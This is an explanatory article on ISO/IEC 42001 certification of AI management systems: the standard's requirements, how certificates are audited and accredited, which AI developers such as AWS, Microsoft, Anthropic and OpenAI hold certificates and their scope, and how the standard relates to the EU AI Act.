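# ISO/IEC 42001 certification of AI developers and what it shows about safety

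## What ISO/IEC 42001 requires and how certificates are issued

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how organisations manage their work with artificial intelligence. It was published in December 2023 and applies both to companies that build AI systems and to companies that only use them. A company can hire a private audit firm, called a certification body, to check whether it follows the standard. The firm examines the company's policies, records and practice, and issues a certificate if they meet the requirements. Several developers of the most capable AI models, including Anthropic and OpenAI, hold such certificates. People who work on AI governance disagree about what outsiders can learn from the certificates about the safety of those models. The disagreement depends in part on what the auditors examine, how long they spend on it and who supervises them.

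The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish the standard jointly. Their members are national standards bodies, which take part in the technical committees that draft the texts (ISO, 2025). A joint committee, JTC 1, handles information technology, and its subcommittee SC 42 handles AI. According to the Standards Council of Canada's *AI accreditation pilot lessons learned report* (2024), Canadian experts on SC 42 proposed an AI management standard in 2020, and hundreds of experts then worked on the text. ISO sells the standard but does not certify organisations against it.

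### Clauses, controls and assessments

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard, which means it specifies how an organisation should run part of its affairs, as ISO 9001 does for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 does for information security. An AI management system consists of the policies, roles, risk assessments, records and reviews by which an organisation governs its AI work. *ISO/IEC 42001*, an explainer from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), states that certification covers this system and not any product or service, so a company that runs a chatbot can hold a certificate for its management system but not for the chatbot.

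The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which CertPro's *ISO 42001 Certification in Vancouver* outlines, from organisational context to continual improvement. Clause 4 (context) requires the organisation to determine its role with regard to AI, who has a stake in its AI work and what its management system covers. Clause 5 (leadership) requires top management to adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. Clause 6 (planning) is the core. It requires the organisation to assess the risks of its AI, decide how to treat them, assess the effects of its systems on people and set objectives. Clause 7 (support) covers resources, staff competence and documents. Clause 8 (operation) requires the organisation to carry out its plans and repeat the risk and impact assessments at intervals. Clause 9 (evaluation) requires monitoring, internal audits and management reviews, and clause 10 (improvement)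 requires the organisation to correct its failures and remove their causes.

In the risk assessment, the organisation considers what could keep it from meeting its objectives for AI, how likely that is and how serious it would be. In the impact assessment, it considers the consequences of an AI system for individuals, groups and societies, and it must take the results into account when it assesses risk.

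Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable, and its management approves whatever risk remains after treatment. The standard sets no numerical limit on risk and no test that a model must pass. An auditor can object that a company lacks criteria, applies them inconsistently or has left some of its activities out of the assessment, but has no external threshold by which to reject the criteria as too lax.

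Annex A of the standard lists 38 controls under nine objectives, according to Tesseract Academy's *The Only Public Crosswalk to ISO 42001 Names Zero of Its Controls* (2026), an analysis of what outsiders can verify about a certificate. The objectives cover AI policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the life cycle of AI systems, data, information for users and other affected people, responsible use, and relations with suppliers and customers. Annex B gives guidance on putting the controls into practice. A company does not have to apply all 38. It draws up a Statement of Applicability, which lists the controls it applies and those it leaves out, with reasons, and the auditors work from that list. The certificate alone does not show which controls the company left out, as Tesseract Academy points out, so a customer who wants to know has to ask for the Statement.

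An inventory of AI systems is a good example of how a control is made specific enough for an auditor to check. In the Canadian pilot, which used a draft of the standard, the accounting firm Ernst & Young assessed ATB Financial, a financial institution in Alberta. The assessors turned the controls of Annex A and the guidance of Annex B into a questionnaire, but had to add their own detail before the bank could tell what evidence they expected, including for its inventory. An auditor checking an inventory would ask for the list, the procedure for adding a system to it, the name of the person responsible and records of recent changes. The auditor could then visit a department, ask the staff which models they use and look for those models on the list.

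The bank and its assessors had the most trouble determining whether the inventory included every model, since AI also turns up in teams outside the usual technical groups, in open-source tools, in vendors' products and in older business software. The Standards Council of Canada also reported that participants debated what words such as "organization" and "bias" covered, and that it was unclear how an auditor should judge a company that manages older kinds of AI well and generative AI less well. Sartoretto (2025) concluded in *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* that the standard is deliberately general, and that in higher-risk settings it needs a companion scheme for the sector, with testable criteria and rules for sampling.

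### From application to certificate

Two further standards set the rules for the audit. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to bodies that certify any kind of management system, and ISO/IEC 42006 supplements it for AI. ISO sells these too, but India's accreditation body, NABCB, has reproduced their clauses in a checklist for applicants, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*. The procedure below follows that checklist.

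A company first proposes a scope of certification, meaning the units, products and activities that the audited management system covers. It also describes its sites and outsourced work and discloses whether a consultant helped it prepare. The certification body checks that it has the competence to do the audit and may decline. It must also ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. This limits the company's ability to exclude parts of a single AI system, but the company can still leave another product or business unit out of the scope.

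In stage 1 the auditors read documents to study the design of the management system, the AI policy and the risk assessment. They judge whether the company is ready for stage 2 and point out weaknesses that could count against it later. In stage 2 they use interviews, observation and records to check whether the system works and whether the company follows its own policies and procedures. They examine only a sample, and at the closing meeting they have to tell the company that this leaves some uncertainty.

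Before the audit, the company tells the certification body about any relevant material, such as source code or raw data, that it cannot show because it is confidential. If the certification body concludes that it cannot audit the system adequately without that material, the audit has to wait until the two sides agree on access. Otherwise, the audit goes ahead without it. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore does not show whether the auditors examined code or data.

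When the auditors find that the company does not meet a requirement, they record a nonconformity and the evidence for it. They may not suggest a cause or a remedy, because that would make them the company's advisers, so the company has to analyse the cause and propose a correction itself. For a minor nonconformity, the certification body only has to accept the company's plan, so a newly certified company may still have minor faults to correct. For a major nonconformity, which is a failure that affects whether the management system can achieve its intended results, the certification body must verify the correction before it issues a certificate. If it cannot do so within six months of the end of stage 2, it has to conduct stage 2 again.

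People who took no part in the audit then make the certification decision. A certificate normally lasts three years. The certification body carries out a surveillance audit at least once in each calendar year between full audits, the first within 12 months of the decision. These audits are smaller but always cover internal audits, complaints, earlier nonconformities and changes to the system, among other items. A recertification audit in the third year examines the whole system again. Between audits, the company must report without delay anything that could affect its system. ISO/IEC 17021-1 gives examples such as new owners, new key managers and major changes to processes, but does not list the release of a new AI model. The certification body can audit at short notice after a complaint, and it must suspend a certificate if the company seriously or persistently fails to meet the requirements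 or refuses surveillance audits.

The audited company pays the certification body fees for the application, the initial certification and its upkeep. The certification body's income therefore comes from the companies it judges, and a dissatisfied client can move to a competitor. ISO/IEC 17021-1 leaves this arrangement in place, but it treats finances and contracts as possible threats to impartiality and sets several rules to counter them. A certification body may not offer management system consultancy or carry out internal audits for the companies it certifies. An individual who has advised a company normally has to wait two years before taking part in its audit. The certification body must also show that commercial pressure does not sway its decisions.

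### Who checks the certification bodies

Anyone can set up as an auditor and sell certificates. Accreditation is meant to separate competent firms from the rest. An accreditation body, usually one per country, examines the certification body's procedures and staff against ISO/IEC 17021-1 and sends assessors to watch some of its audits. Accreditation is voluntary, and some firms sell certificates without it. Jose Costa of MHM Advisory, a Canadian certification body, warned in Sartoretto's article about cheap offers from firms whose competence and impartiality nobody had checked. The warning is still valid even though Costa's firm competes with those sellers.

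Accreditation bodies also charge for their work, so part of what an audited company pays reaches them. The Dutch accreditation body split the development costs of its programme equally among the three certification bodies in its pilot and set a contribution of 1,750 euros for firms that joined in the following two years, according to RvA's *Pilot for accreditation of certification of AI management systems under ISO 42001* (2024). The International Accreditation Forum issued mandatory rules for the national accreditation bodies, including one for information-security certification in May 2024 (IAF, 2024). The forum ceased operations on 1 January 2026, and its website now refers visitors to Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated.

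In the United States, ANAB, the accreditation board linked to ANSI, opened its ISO/IEC 42001 programme in January 2024, and 15 certification bodies applied before it had accredited any. Schellman (2024) announced on 24 September 2024 that it was the first to be accredited by ANAB. BSI, the British standards and certification company, obtained accreditation from the Dutch accreditation body RvA in December 2024 (BSI, 2024). UKAS, the British accreditation body, was still running its pilot in September 2025, when it listed seven certification bodies that were close to finishing. Witnessed audits were then under way in Britain, the United States, China and India.

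BSI was the first of the seven to gain UKAS accreditation, and it published the news on 17 November 2025 (BSI, 2025). UKAS's own announcement is undated. A trade association's notice, BMTA's *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification* (2026), is dated 27 January 2026, but that must be when the notice was reposted. DEKRA obtained ANAB accreditation in November 2025, according to its *New Certification Provides Independent Proof of Responsible AI Governance* (2025), and DQS did so in February 2026 (DQS, 2026). BSI became the first firm to hold accreditation from all three bodies when ANAB approved it in March 2026 (BSI, 2026).

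Such a claim can be hard to confirm. UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* directs the public to the UKAS website for the list of bodies accredited for ISO/IEC 42001. But when Tesseract Academy searched more than 9,000 records from the UKAS register in August 2026, it did not find the number 42001 in any of them. It advises asking the certification body directly for its accreditation schedule.

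### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, supplements the general rules (ISO, 2025). Its additions mainly concern auditors' competence and independence, the wording of certificates and the length of audits.

An auditor needs education or training equivalent to university level, at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI systems, and 24 hours of audit training. Within the past five years, the auditor must also have spent ten days auditing management systems or taken part in three such audits. One year of AI-related work is a modest requirement for an individual, but the standard compensates by requiring the audit team collectively to know machine learning methods, impact assessment, bias, data quality and every control in Annex A. Team leaders should have taken part in three ISO/IEC 42001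 audits. Few people had done so in 2025, and three information-security audits are accepted instead for up to two years after the standard's year of publication.

To prevent conflicts of interest, ISO/IEC 42006 bars a certification body from advising its clients on their management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management. The body may teach public courses with generic content, but it may not recommend specific solutions or relabel an internal audit as an "inspection" to get around the ban. It also may not outsource certification audits. The certificate must identify the version of the Statement of Applicability it is based on and state that it does not authorise the holder to label products, processes or services.

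The annex on audit time ties the length of an audit to the number of people involved in the AI life cycle and to the company's role. The audit firm Sensiba has published the baseline figures. If eight people at a start-up design, build, test and deploy an AI product, they count as "AI producers", and the baseline for one to ten producers is 5.0 auditor days. One auditor can work all five days or two can work two and a half days each, but splitting the work may not reduce the total. Four more people who spend half their time on AI would count as two full-time staff, which would bring the headcount to ten and leave the baseline at 5.0 days. One more full-time engineer would move the company into the next band, at 6.0 days.

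| People in scope | AI producer | AI developer, provider or user | Several roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5.0 days | 3.5 days | 6.5 days |
| 11–15 | 6.0 days | 4.0 days | 8.0 days |
| 46–65 | 10.0 days | 7.0 days | 13.0 days |
| 126–175 | 13.0 days | 9.0 days | 17.5 days |

Audit time grows much more slowly than the workforce. An audit of a company with 150 people in scope lasts 2.6 times as long as an audit of a company with ten, so the time per person falls from half a day to less than a tenth of a day. This is partly reasonable, because a large company may have a single AI policy and a single method of risk assessment, just as a small one does. But it also has more teams and more models, and the auditors see a smaller share of them. Sensiba's table ends at 175 people.

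These figures are a baseline. The contents list of the final draft, which ISO (2025) circulated before publication, has entries for factors that adjust the baseline and for surveillance audits, recertification and companies with several sites. The headcount includes only people within the scope of certification, including contractors, so a company that chooses a narrower scope also gets a shorter audit.

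### The nineteen months between the two standards

Certification bodies began to sell ISO/IEC 42001 certificates well before ISO/IEC 42006 existed. According to Tesseract Academy, ISO/IEC 42006 was published in July 2025, roughly nineteen months after ISO/IEC 42001 was published in December 2023. Some certification bodies also issued certificates during this period before they were accredited. ISMS.online's press release *AI Clearing Achieves World’s First ISO 42001 Certification* (May 2024) announced a certificate almost five months before ANAB accredited its first certification body. BSI certified KPMG Australia a month before receiving its own accreditation. A-LIGN, an American audit firm, certified the video company Synthesia before it was accredited. Once accredited, A-LIGN told existing customers that their certificates would now count as accredited.

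In the meantime, accreditation bodies had ISO/IEC 17021-1, which already provided basic safeguards of independence by banning consultancy for clients and requiring a separate certification decision. It also requires certification bodies to define the skills their auditors need for each type of management system and to have a procedure for calculating audit time, but it lets them decide the content of both. Until July 2025, no published international standard specified how much an auditor of AI management systems had to know about AI, or how many days an audit should take.

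Some accreditation bodies worked from the draft of ISO/IEC 42006 before it was final. The Standards Council of Canada used it to accredit MHM Advisory, its first certification body for ISO/IEC 42001, and began moving the firm to the final requirements once they appeared. Elias Rafoul, the council's head of accreditation, told Sartoretto that the pilot had given enough evidence to set expectations without waiting for the final text. The Dutch and British accreditation bodies ran their own pilots. According to ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001*, ANAB now assesses applicants against ISO/IEC 42006 and its own Accreditation Rule 59.

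An early certificate still has some value, and Tesseract Academy does not suggest that anyone acted improperly. But a buyer who holds one should check whether it was issued before the certification body was accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 specifically, because accreditation for information security or quality does not carry over. On the normal three-year cycle, the last certificates from the gap come up for renewal by the middle of 2028, so the difference will fade with time.

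## Which AI developers hold certificates and what they cover

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud, Anthropic and Microsoft obtained their first ISO/IEC 42001 certificates between November 2024 and March 2025, before ISO/IEC 42006 existed. All four say they used accredited certification bodies. IBM and OpenAI also say they are certified. The table lists what the companies have disclosed, and a dash marks an unconfirmed detail.

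| Company | Date | Certification body (accreditation body) | Coverage, as the company describes it | Later audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | November 2024 | Schellman (ANAB) | Bedrock, Q Business, Textract, Transcribe | November 2025, no findings |
| Google | December 2024 | — | Google Cloud Platform, Workspace, Gemini app | — |
| Anthropic | January 2025 | Schellman (ANAB) | The company's AI management system | — |
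| Microsoft | March 2025 | Mastermind (IAS) | 365 Copilot, Copilot Chat; later Copilot Studio | March 2026, no nonconformities |
| Microsoft | July 2025 | Mastermind (IAS) | Azure AI Foundry Models, Security Copilot | — |
| IBM | — | — | Granite language models | — |
| OpenAI | By June 2026 | — | Consumer and business products and models | — |
| Oracle | Certificate unconfirmed | — | — | — |

These descriptions come from announcements and compliance pages. The exact scope of certification is on the certificate, which may be more precise or narrower than the company's summary. AWS gives customers its certificate through its management console, Microsoft and Anthropic use their own compliance portals, and Google refers readers to an international database.

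### Cloud services and products

AWS's certificate originally covered four services, according to Patil's *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023*: Amazon Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models from Amazon and other developers; Q Business, an assistant for company staff; Textract, which extracts text from scanned documents; and Transcribe, which converts speech to text. AWS's customer FAQ, *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, names Schellman as the certification body and describes the certificate as covering AWS's AI management process "over a specified scope of services". It refers readers to the certificate for the services now in scope. Neither text mentions training Amazon's own models or using unreleased ones internally.

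Google first announced an accredited certificate for Google Cloud's AI management system on 18 December 2024, in *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified* (Manfra, 2024). The announcement did not name the auditor or any service. A later compliance page, Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001*, lists the products Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app as certified. The page does not mention Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, or specify whether the audited management system includes training.

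It is also hard to tell which of Google's cloud services its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers. Google Cloud publishes a list of well over a hundred services and their certificates and audit reports. The version of 11 May 2026 has columns for information security and payment-card security, among others, but none for ISO/IEC 42001. The list shows that the Gemini app has an information-security certificate, but not whether the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a particular cloud service.

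Microsoft has announced two certifications. The first covered Copilot Chat and the related Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Excel and other office programs. Bell (2025), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification*, named Mastermind as the certification body. Mastermind is accredited by the International Accreditation Service (IAS), another American accreditation body. Microsoft had previously hired the accounting firm EY to assess Copilot against the standard and help improve its practices. As the certification body, Mastermind could not have given that help.

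Mastermind also issued the second certification, which covers Azure AI Foundry Models, a service for using models hosted on Microsoft's cloud, and Security Copilot, an assistant for security staff. Microsoft states that the Foundry scope includes the Azure OpenAI models, which are OpenAI's models offered as a Microsoft service. An OpenAI model can therefore fall under Microsoft's certifications for Foundry and 365 Copilot as well as OpenAI's own. Microsoft's certifications concern how it selects, hosts and monitors the model, so only OpenAI's could cover how the model was trained.

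Oracle says it is among the first cloud providers to "pursue" the standard, but that does not establish that it has a certificate.

### Companies certified as model developers

Anthropic announced its certificate on 13 January 2025. Schellman issued it, less than four months after gaining accreditation from ANAB. Anthropic (2025) described the certified framework as including policies for how it designs, develops and deploys AI systems, as well as testing, monitoring and assigned responsibilities. This suggests that the management system covers model development, but the description lists the system's contents and does not state the certificate's scope.

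An Anthropic help article lists ISO/IEC 42001 among the credentials for the company's commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the programming interface that businesses use, and refers users of the consumer versions of Claude to a separate article. The two articles do not make clear whether the certificate covers the whole company or only its business products, and neither mentions models that Anthropic's staff use before release. The certificate on Anthropic's Trust Center is the document to check on both points.

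OpenAI has published the broadest description of any frontier developer in the table. According to OpenAI's *Security & privacy*, its AI management system covers its models and its products for consumers and businesses, and applies to the company as both a producer and a provider of AI. In the standard, a producer designs and builds AI systems, while a provider supplies them to others. At least some development work is probably in scope, since the description includes models and the producer role. However, it does not specify whether training is covered, and "models" may or may not include those that OpenAI uses only internally.

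The evidence for OpenAI's certificate is also thinner than for the others. The security page carries a badge marked "ISO 42001 Certified" but gives no date, auditor or accreditation body. The introduction to OpenAI's *Trust Portal* names four other ISO standards but not this one, although the public can view the company's information-security certificate there. StackPosture's *OpenAI*, an entry in a third-party tracker of suppliers' credentials, recorded ISO/IEC 42001 as confirmed against the portal on 10 June 2026. Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) matched eight business products to three audit programmes, none of them ISO/IEC 42001. There is no strong reason to doubt that the certificate exists, since a large customer could easily expose a false claim, but its date and exact scope remain unconfirmed.

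Gauthier and Leist, in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*, reported that IBM earned certification of the AI management system for Granite, a family of language models it releases openly. This scope is closer to model development than a list of hosted services is. But Granite models are not frontier models, so the certificate does not show how the standard works at a company that trains frontier models.

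None of the public descriptions of certificate coverage from AWS, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic or OpenAI explicitly includes the internal use of unreleased models. This may not matter much to customers, who only use the released product, but it matters more to anyone who wants to know how a developer handles a new model in the months before release.

### Microsoft's audit of March 2026

Microsoft 365 Copilot changed a great deal in the year before its second audit. It had previously relied on OpenAI's models. By the time of the audit, GPT-5 was the default and customers could also choose Anthropic's Claude models, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test*. Microsoft had also added Copilot Studio, its tool for building custom assistants, to the management system, which raised the number of covered AI systems from two to three.

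Microsoft had also changed its internal reviews. It merged some steps of its responsible-AI assessment, added a structured method for identifying harms before release, and reserved senior oversight for higher-impact systems and features. AI agents now help its engineers with the assessments, while people make the final decisions. Before Microsoft adds another company's model, the supplier goes through a security and privacy review.

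The auditors recorded no nonconformities and no suggestions for improvement. Microsoft called the March 2026 audit a "recertification", and Help Net Security repeated the word. But under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a recertification audit comes at the end of the three-year cycle, which would be by March 2028 for a certificate issued in March 2025. Collab365's *Microsoft 365 Copilot passes another AI governance audit* correctly identifies the 2026 audit as a surveillance audit. Oliver Bell, the Microsoft manager responsible for compliance in this area, told Help Net Security that recertification was "the annual proof point of continuous improvement", and an annual schedule fits a surveillance audit.

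A surveillance audit still has to cover changes to the management system, so the auditors had to consider Microsoft's move to several suppliers. They might have asked for the security and privacy review of Anthropic, checked who approved it, and compared its date with the date customers first got access to Claude. If Microsoft had skipped the review or done it after the launch, the auditors would have had grounds to record a nonconformity. The clean result is therefore some evidence that Microsoft follows its own procedure for adding models, at least in the cases the auditors sampled.

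Microsoft's certificate for Copilot is much weaker evidence about the models. Neither GPT-5 nor Claude had to pass a test for the certificate, and Anthropic's training of Claude is outside Microsoft's management system. The auditors also had to judge the new, tiered reviews by Microsoft's own criteria for risk. The certificate does not cover how customers set up Copilot either. Collab365 points out that it does not apply to a customer's own documents, access permissions or deployment of agents, so an assistant might still show an employee a file that the company forgot to restrict.

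Even after the audit, it was not entirely clear which Microsoft services the certificate covered. In April 2026, Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* still listed only Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat as in scope, not Copilot Studio, most likely because nobody had updated the page. Customers can check the certificate and audit report on Microsoft's Service Trust Portal. The audit report may be the most informative document any of these companies offers, since a certificate alone does not describe what the auditors did.

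AWS's surveillance audit of November 2025 also ended without findings, but Patil's announcement does not state how long the audit took or what the auditors sampled. Two clean audits are not enough to show how strict such audits usually are. Companies also have a reason to announce clean results and keep quiet about poor ones, so announced results are probably better than average.

### Looking up a certificate

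A buyer might check these details in the STAR registry, a public register of information about the security of cloud services and, more recently, AI. It is run by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. The *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) has an entry for ISO/IEC 42001 dated 21 October 2025, nine months after Anthropic announced its certificate. The entry describes the company and the standard but does not name the auditor or state the certificate's scope.

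Microsoft has disclosed more. In November 2025, Microsoft 365 obtained the Cloud Security Alliance's "STAR for AI Level 2", which requires an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and two completed questionnaires, one on AI controls and one on cloud security. Vaiti (2025), in *Microsoft leads the way earning CSA STAR for AI 42001*, explained that the alliance checks the answers for completeness, clarity and maturity of governance. The answers are still Microsoft's own account of its practices. Microsoft has also written a document explaining how 365 Copilot meets every control in Annex A, which partly makes up for the lack of detail on individual controls in the certificate. OpenAI's STAR listing is at Level 1, a self-assessment of cloud security, and adds no information about its AI management system.

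The other candidate is IAF CertSearch, the international database to which Google refers its customers. It works for a buyer who already has a certificate number. But Tesseract Academy found that users cannot list the certificates issued by a given certification body, so nobody can browse the database to see who is certified. Its coverage is also incomplete. An international rule in force since October 2024 requires certification bodies to use the database, but DAkkS, the German accreditation body, does not enforce it. DAkkS's *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database* warns that voluntary publication there may breach accreditation law, because the data would be stored outside the EU.

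For this reason, a failed search is poor evidence that a company has no certificate. The table leaves out Meta, xAI, Mistral and the main Chinese developers because their status is unconfirmed, but they may be certified. Google DeepMind's status is also unconfirmed, because Google's certificate may or may not cover its work. A buyer can ask the developer for the certificate and its scope statement.

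### The number of certificates worldwide

No reliable worldwide count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates exists. The ISO Survey tallies certificates by standard each year, and IAF CertSearch (2025) hosts its results from 1993 to 2024. The *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) counted 96,709 certificates for the information-security standard ISO/IEC 27001 and almost 1.5 million for the quality standard ISO 9001, but did not list ISO/IEC 42001. Small numbers alone do not explain the omission, because the survey included a standard with only 26 certificates.

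The remaining figures come from companies with a commercial interest. ISMS.online, which sells compliance software, put the number of certified organisations at fewer than 500 in early 2026. NovelVista, a training company, cited industry compilations estimating about 350 by mid-2026 and acknowledged that ISO keeps no official total. In October 2026, the Malaysian technology company Aventra Group said in a press release that it was one of fewer than 400 certificate holders worldwide (*Among the Giants*, LiveNews.co.nz, 2026).

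These numbers are weak evidence. A company that has just been certified, or that sells help with certification, benefits if certificates seem rare. The figures also did not rise during 2026, although more certification bodies were gaining accreditation, so the later ones may repeat old estimates. The true number could be considerably higher.

Even so, ISO/IEC 42001 certification is probably still far less common than certification to ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard. If 500 organisations held one ISO/IEC 42001 certificate each, there would be about one for every 190 ISO/IEC 27001 certificates counted in the 2024 survey. Only a handful of the organisations certified to ISO/IEC 42001 train frontier models. Aventra, for example, sells workforce-management software and is certified to the same standard as Anthropic.

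## The case for certification as evidence for customers and regulators

A company that buys an AI service usually cannot interview the supplier's engineers or read its risk assessments. Supporters of ISO/IEC 42001 argue that certification largely makes up for this. An outside auditor has checked that named people are responsible for the supplier's AI, that the supplier assesses risks, and that it follows up on problems. The auditor returns every year, and all the supplier's customers can rely on the same audit.

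Certified companies make much the same case. Anthropic called its certificate "independent validation" that it has a framework to identify, assess and mitigate risks, and hoped it would reassure partners and the public. AWS tells customers that a third party has confirmed its "proactive steps" to manage the risks and opportunities of AI. It also warns that using a certified service does not make customers certified, although it may make their own certification easier. That is plausible, because a customer that builds on Amazon Bedrock and seeks its own certificate has to show auditors how it manages its suppliers.

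A single certification audit could replace much of the work of answering customers' questionnaires. Suppose 200 customers each send a supplier 60 questions about its AI policies, responsibilities and risk assessments. The supplier then has to answer 12,000 questions about the same few facts, and the customers have little means of checking the answers. Auditors see records that customers do not. Joe Sigman, an auditor at Schellman, lists standardising answers to such questionnaires as one reason companies seek certification. Sigman (2025) writes in *ISO 42001* that stage 1 of the audit typically takes one or two days and stage 2 one to three weeks, which is more time than most customers could spend on one supplier.

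The yearly surveillance audit matters because a company could otherwise write its policies for the first audit and then forget them. Sigman says these audits concentrate on clauses 8 to 10, which cover operation, evaluation and improvement, plus a sample of the Annex A controls. If a supplier promised in its first audit to review customer complaints every month, the auditor can ask a year later for the minutes of those reviews.

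Regulators could benefit too, even where the law gives the certificate no special status. A certified company should have an inventory of its AI systems, a named person responsible for them and dated records of its risk decisions. After an incident, an investigator could ask for those records and compare them with what happened. If the standard led the company to keep records it might not otherwise have kept, certification would help the regulator even if the regulator did not trust the auditor's judgement.

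### Do buyers ask for it?

In August 2026, Anda Bologa of CEPA, a transatlantic policy institute, called ISO/IEC 42001 AI's "first global trust mark". Bologa argued that the certificate gives nervous corporate customers evidence of an outside examination at a time when governments have delayed binding rules or decided against them. Bologa acknowledged that the certificate does not guarantee that ChatGPT gives accurate answers or that nobody can misuse Claude.

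Bologa's example was Synthesia, a London company that makes AI video software. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia said that rigid rules such as the EU AI Act are hard to keep current with the technology, and that "standards gave us structure around AI-specific risk management, data security, and privacy." Synthesia has an interest in lighter regulation, but its account helps explain why a company might adopt the standard. The benefit Voica described is internal, and a company can get it without hiring an auditor. His account therefore explains why Synthesia follows ISO/IEC 42001 better than it explains why customers should trust the certificate.

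The best evidence of demand is a purchasing rule at Microsoft. Sigman, writing for Schellman, which sells these audits, reported in May 2025 that Microsoft's Supplier Security and Privacy Assurance programme required some suppliers with high-risk uses of AI to obtain ISO/IEC 42001 certification. Despite Schellman's commercial interest, a binding rule is much stronger evidence than an auditor's general statement that demand is growing. Microsoft is also using the certificate as supporters intend, to avoid examining every supplier itself.

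One company's rule does not show that the certificate is trusted worldwide. How often public tenders require it is unconfirmed. In the United States, government buyers seem to look first to the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, wrote that American agencies and procurement processes increasingly treat the framework as an expected baseline. The framework is voluntary and has no certification scheme, so a supplier can say that it follows the framework but cannot present a certificate.

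The small number of certificates also suggests that most buyers do not yet require one. If the estimates of fewer than 500 certified organisations are even roughly right, a general requirement would exclude nearly every AI supplier. Bologa's evidence for the trust mark is mainly a list of well-known companies that hold certificates, which shows that suppliers expect certification to help them, but not how many customers have changed a purchasing decision because of it.

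A wider requirement would also have drawbacks. Bologa warned that small vendors may struggle to pay for consultants and auditors. For a small start-up, preparing the policies, assessments and internal audits probably costs more than the certification audit. A buyer that demands certification from every supplier might therefore lose some, and not necessarily the least careful ones.

### What the certificate is worth under the EU AI Act

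The certificate's legal value matters most under the EU AI Act, which requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems, including those used in recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, to run a quality management system. ISO/IEC 42001 gives no presumption of conformity with this requirement, even though it appears to fit it. Under that presumption, a company that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

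The presumption is valuable because, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, it shifts the burden of proof to the public authorities, which must show that the company does not comply. A standard gives this protection only if a European standards body has developed it at the Commission's request, the Commission has found that it reflects the law, and the EU has published a reference to it in its Official Journal. European bodies can adopt international standards in this process, so ISO/IEC 42001's international origin did not rule it out. But the Commission requested a new standard because the "goals and definitions" of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system in the Act.

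The mismatch is partly about whose risks count. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, published in October 2024 by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, whereas the Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. For example, software that ranks job applicants might slightly disadvantage older ones. The harm to the objectives of the company that sells it may be small, since its customers may never notice, but the harm to the applicants may be serious.

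This contrast is somewhat overstated for ISO/IEC 42001, because its impact assessment covers harm to individuals. But, as Dhiman points out, which risks count as high or unacceptable under the standard depends on context, contracts or the law.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC published the new standard, EN 18286:2026 (drafted as prEN 18286), in July 2026. Their *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) called it the first standard in support of the Act. Bologa wrote in August that it would give a presumption of conformity once the Commission recognised it. The Commission has since recognised it. According to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, the standard became applicable on 14 October 2026 after the Official Journal published Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

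| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286:2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published | December 2023 | July 2026 |
| Main users | Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
| Structure | Clauses shared with other ISO management standards | Follows Article 17 of the AI Act |
| Main purpose | To govern an organisation's AI work | To meet the Act's quality management requirements |
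| Presumption of conformity | No | Yes, for the legal requirements it covers |

In a July webinar, BSI (2026) compared the quality management requirements in Article 17 of the Act with ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001, the two ISO standards a company might already follow. Article 17 requires a strategy for regulatory compliance, including the assessment a system must undergo before sale. BSI found nothing corresponding to this in either standard. BSI sells certification to both, so it had no commercial reason to understate what they offer.

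Much of the earlier work can still carry over. The Joint Research Centre acknowledged that a European standard could reuse some of ISO/IEC 42001's technical and organisational clauses. Pötsch (2024), in *Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act*, likewise considered ISO/IEC 42001 a foundation for the Act's risk and quality management requirements, though an incomplete one. The recruitment company could probably keep its AI inventory, assigned responsibilities, staff training, document control and internal audits. It would have to add the compliance strategy, procedures for designing and testing each high-risk system, a plan for monitoring systems after sale and a way to report serious incidents to the authorities. It would also have to reconsider its risk criteria to account for applicants' rights.

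Companies have some time to do this. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation amending the Act, postponed the high-risk obligations and entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Dhiman gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed areas such as employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate.

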